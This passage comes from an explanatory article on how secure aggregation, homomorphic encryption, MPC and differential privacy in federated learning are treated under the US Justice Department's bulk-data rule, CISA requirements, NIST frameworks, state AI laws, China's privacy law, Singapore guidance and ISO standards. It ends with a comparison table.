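Masked updates alone are therefore unlikely to meet the requirements. Homomorphic encryption with American-held keys is the closest match, partly because the server doesn't need access to the total.

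### When the contract matters more than the cryptography

The answer changes if the Chinese partner is a research hospital instead of a supplier. In one of the Justice Department's examples, an American researcher shares bulk biological data with a researcher in a country of concern to write a paper together. The rule doesn't cover the exchange because no money changes hands. In another example, a university in a country of concern funds the research and requires the American researcher to share the data, which makes the exchange prohibited data brokerage. By the same logic, the rule might let an unpaid federation share readable updates but bar a paid one from sharing even masked updates.

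Genomic projects have fewer options. Homomorphic encryption doesn't make it lawful to hire a company in a country of concern to process bulk genomic data. The exemption for work under a federal grant covers only activities within the scope of that grant.

A European partner that isn't a covered person faces fewer restrictions. If an American company sells or licenses bulk data to it, the contract must forbid the partner from passing the data on to a covered person through a similar deal. The American company must also report any known or suspected breach of that term within 14 days of learning of it. These requirements could affect a commercial federation if its updates count as covered data.

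### What happens to the finished model?

The Justice Department also gives an example of a model that can reveal its training data. An American subsidiary of a company based in a country of concern trains a chatbot on bulk health data, some of which the chatbot can reproduce in its answers. The subsidiary sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent company. The sale to the parent is prohibited data brokerage, even though the licence covers only the chatbot, because the subsidiary knew or should have known that customers could extract the data.

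A company that licenses a federated model to covered persons should therefore test whether the model reveals training data, even if the protocol hid the updates well. The rule doesn't specify a value of ε that would be sufficient in training.

The example also shows a possible gap in the rule. The Justice Department says one reason for the rule is that countries of concern use bulk data to improve their AI. The rule prohibits an American car company from selling its cars' location data to a parent company in such a country for this purpose. But the parent might get much of the same benefit from a model trained on the data in the United States. If the model reveals nothing about individuals, the rule's restrictions on access to data may not apply, so better privacy protection could make it easier to transfer the AI capability that worries the government.

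### Compliance and enforcement

The Justice Department estimates that complying with the rule will cost each small firm about $32,380 a year and the largest $400,460. Besides encryption, these figures include background checks on partners, record-keeping and annual independent audits. For many companies, these tasks are likely to be a bigger burden than the fraction of a second that masking adds to a training round.

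A company can't replace CISA's requirements with other safeguards it considers equally good. CISA also doesn't accept compliance with another security regime as a substitute, because that regime may address different risks. It doesn't specify which combinations of measures are "sufficient". It calls this a compliance question on which it may issue guidance with the Justice Department. If a chosen combination fails to prevent access, the company can't rely on it in future.

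Without more staff to issue licences and formal opinions, the Justice Department may not soon settle whether the rule covers a masked update, but the rule is still binding. Licata wrote in August 2026 that the programme had been largely inert since April 2025, and that the government's budget request for 2027 included no money for it. The department had estimated that the programme needed about $15 million a year. Licata helped to build the programme and is arguing for it. It hasn't been completely idle, since the department's *Data Security* page lists answers to common questions updated in September 2025.

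### NIST guidance and state AI laws

The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute NIST, treats privacy as one characteristic of trustworthy AI. It mentions privacy-enhancing technologies as a way to support privacy, but an organisation can follow the framework without using any of them.

NIST's *Privacy Framework* comes closer to describing secure aggregation. One of its recommended outcomes is to process data in ways that make people harder to observe or link to their data, for example by processing it on local devices or using privacy-preserving cryptography. Together, these two examples describe federated learning with secure aggregation quite well. CISA refers to this outcome in its own requirements but says organisations don't need to apply NIST's frameworks to comply.

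Another NIST guide, SP 800-226 (2025), explains how to evaluate claims about differential privacy. Besides ε, a buyer should check what the guarantee protects, such as one record or everything about one person, and who can see the data before noise is added. The guide doesn't certify products, so a supplier that cites it still has to provide evidence for its claims.

Using these techniques can indirectly help a company under state AI laws. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024 and later postponed it. In its original form, following NIST's AI framework or a comparable one counted when judging an organisation's risk management. A broader Texas law on AI, in effect since January 2026, also refers to NIST guidance in one of its legal defences. Neither law, as passed, names secure aggregation or MPC. A company could cite these techniques as part of its risk management, but using them wouldn't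 establish a defence by itself. Colorado's law was mainly about discrimination, which hidden updates can make harder to investigate.

### China and Singapore

China's Personal Information Protection Law (2021) requires organisations to protect personal information with measures such as encryption and de-identification. The law excludes anonymised information, but only if nobody can identify the person or restore the original information.

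Masked updates would probably be hard to fit within that definition as long as enough clients hold the shares needed to unmask them. If an update reveals personal information, masking looks more like a security measure than anonymisation. This is an inference from the general definition, not an official Chinese ruling on secure aggregation.

The Chinese government also promotes privacy-preserving computation as a way to make more use of data. National guidelines on data infrastructure, published in January 2025, list it among the technologies the country should develop. This support doesn't exempt a project from the rules on sending data abroad. A federation between American and Chinese hospitals would have to comply with both countries' laws, and an arrangement that satisfies one may not satisfy the other.

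Singapore's government advises organisations on federated analytics, in which they analyse their own data and combine only the results. GovTech Singapore's *Risk Management* tells them to start with ordinary controls, such as limits on who may submit queries, minimum group sizes and checks on results before release. They may add privacy-enhancing technologies if these controls aren't enough.

The guide recommends MPC when the participants don't fully trust any single coordinator, and homomorphic encryption or a trusted execution environment when they still want a central coordinator. It recommends differential privacy for the published results.

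GovTech Singapore also warns about users who compare the answers to several related queries. This is the same problem as subtracting one total from another. It suggests restricting the types of query and monitoring patterns of use. A secure aggregation protocol does neither, so a group that uses one would still need these controls.

### What can an auditor check against?

Auditors can use international standards to check the cryptography. ISO/IEC 4922 covers MPC. Its first part (2023) sets out general terms and properties, and its second (2024) specifies methods based on secret sharing. ISO/IEC 18033-6 (2019) covers homomorphic encryption, including the Paillier scheme.

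Conformity with such a standard is useful evidence that a supplier used a recognised method instead of inventing its own, but the auditor still has to check the method's assumptions. For example, a two-server system could fully follow the standard even if one company controls both servers. Conformity also doesn't show that the total is safe to release, that the training data are accurate or that the organisation had the right to use them.

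ISO/IEC 27001 covers how an organisation manages information security. A certificate can show that the organisation has a process for assessing risks and choosing controls, but not that a particular aggregation protocol is secure. When CISA consulted on its requirements, some companies asked it to show how they correspond to standards such as ISO/IEC 27001. CISA left that for possible future guidance, so a certified company still has to check each American requirement separately.

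### Required, optional or a matter of results

None of the rules and guides discussed here requires secure aggregation or MPC. They differ in how much credit an organisation can get for using them:

| Approach | Rule or guide | What an organisation has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Requires protective measures, but not these techniques | China's Personal Information Protection Law | That it uses suitable measures, such as encryption and de-identification |
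| Accepts them as an option, with a required result | CISA's requirements for restricted transactions | That covered persons can't get usable data |
| Suggests them where other controls fall short | GovTech Singapore's guide | Nothing by law, but the guide expects ordinary controls first |
| Focuses on managing risk | NIST's AI framework and the state laws that refer to it | That it identifies and manages its risks, by whatever means |
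| Gives them no credit | The US ban on deals involving bulk genomic data | That the deal is outside the ban, exempt or licensed |
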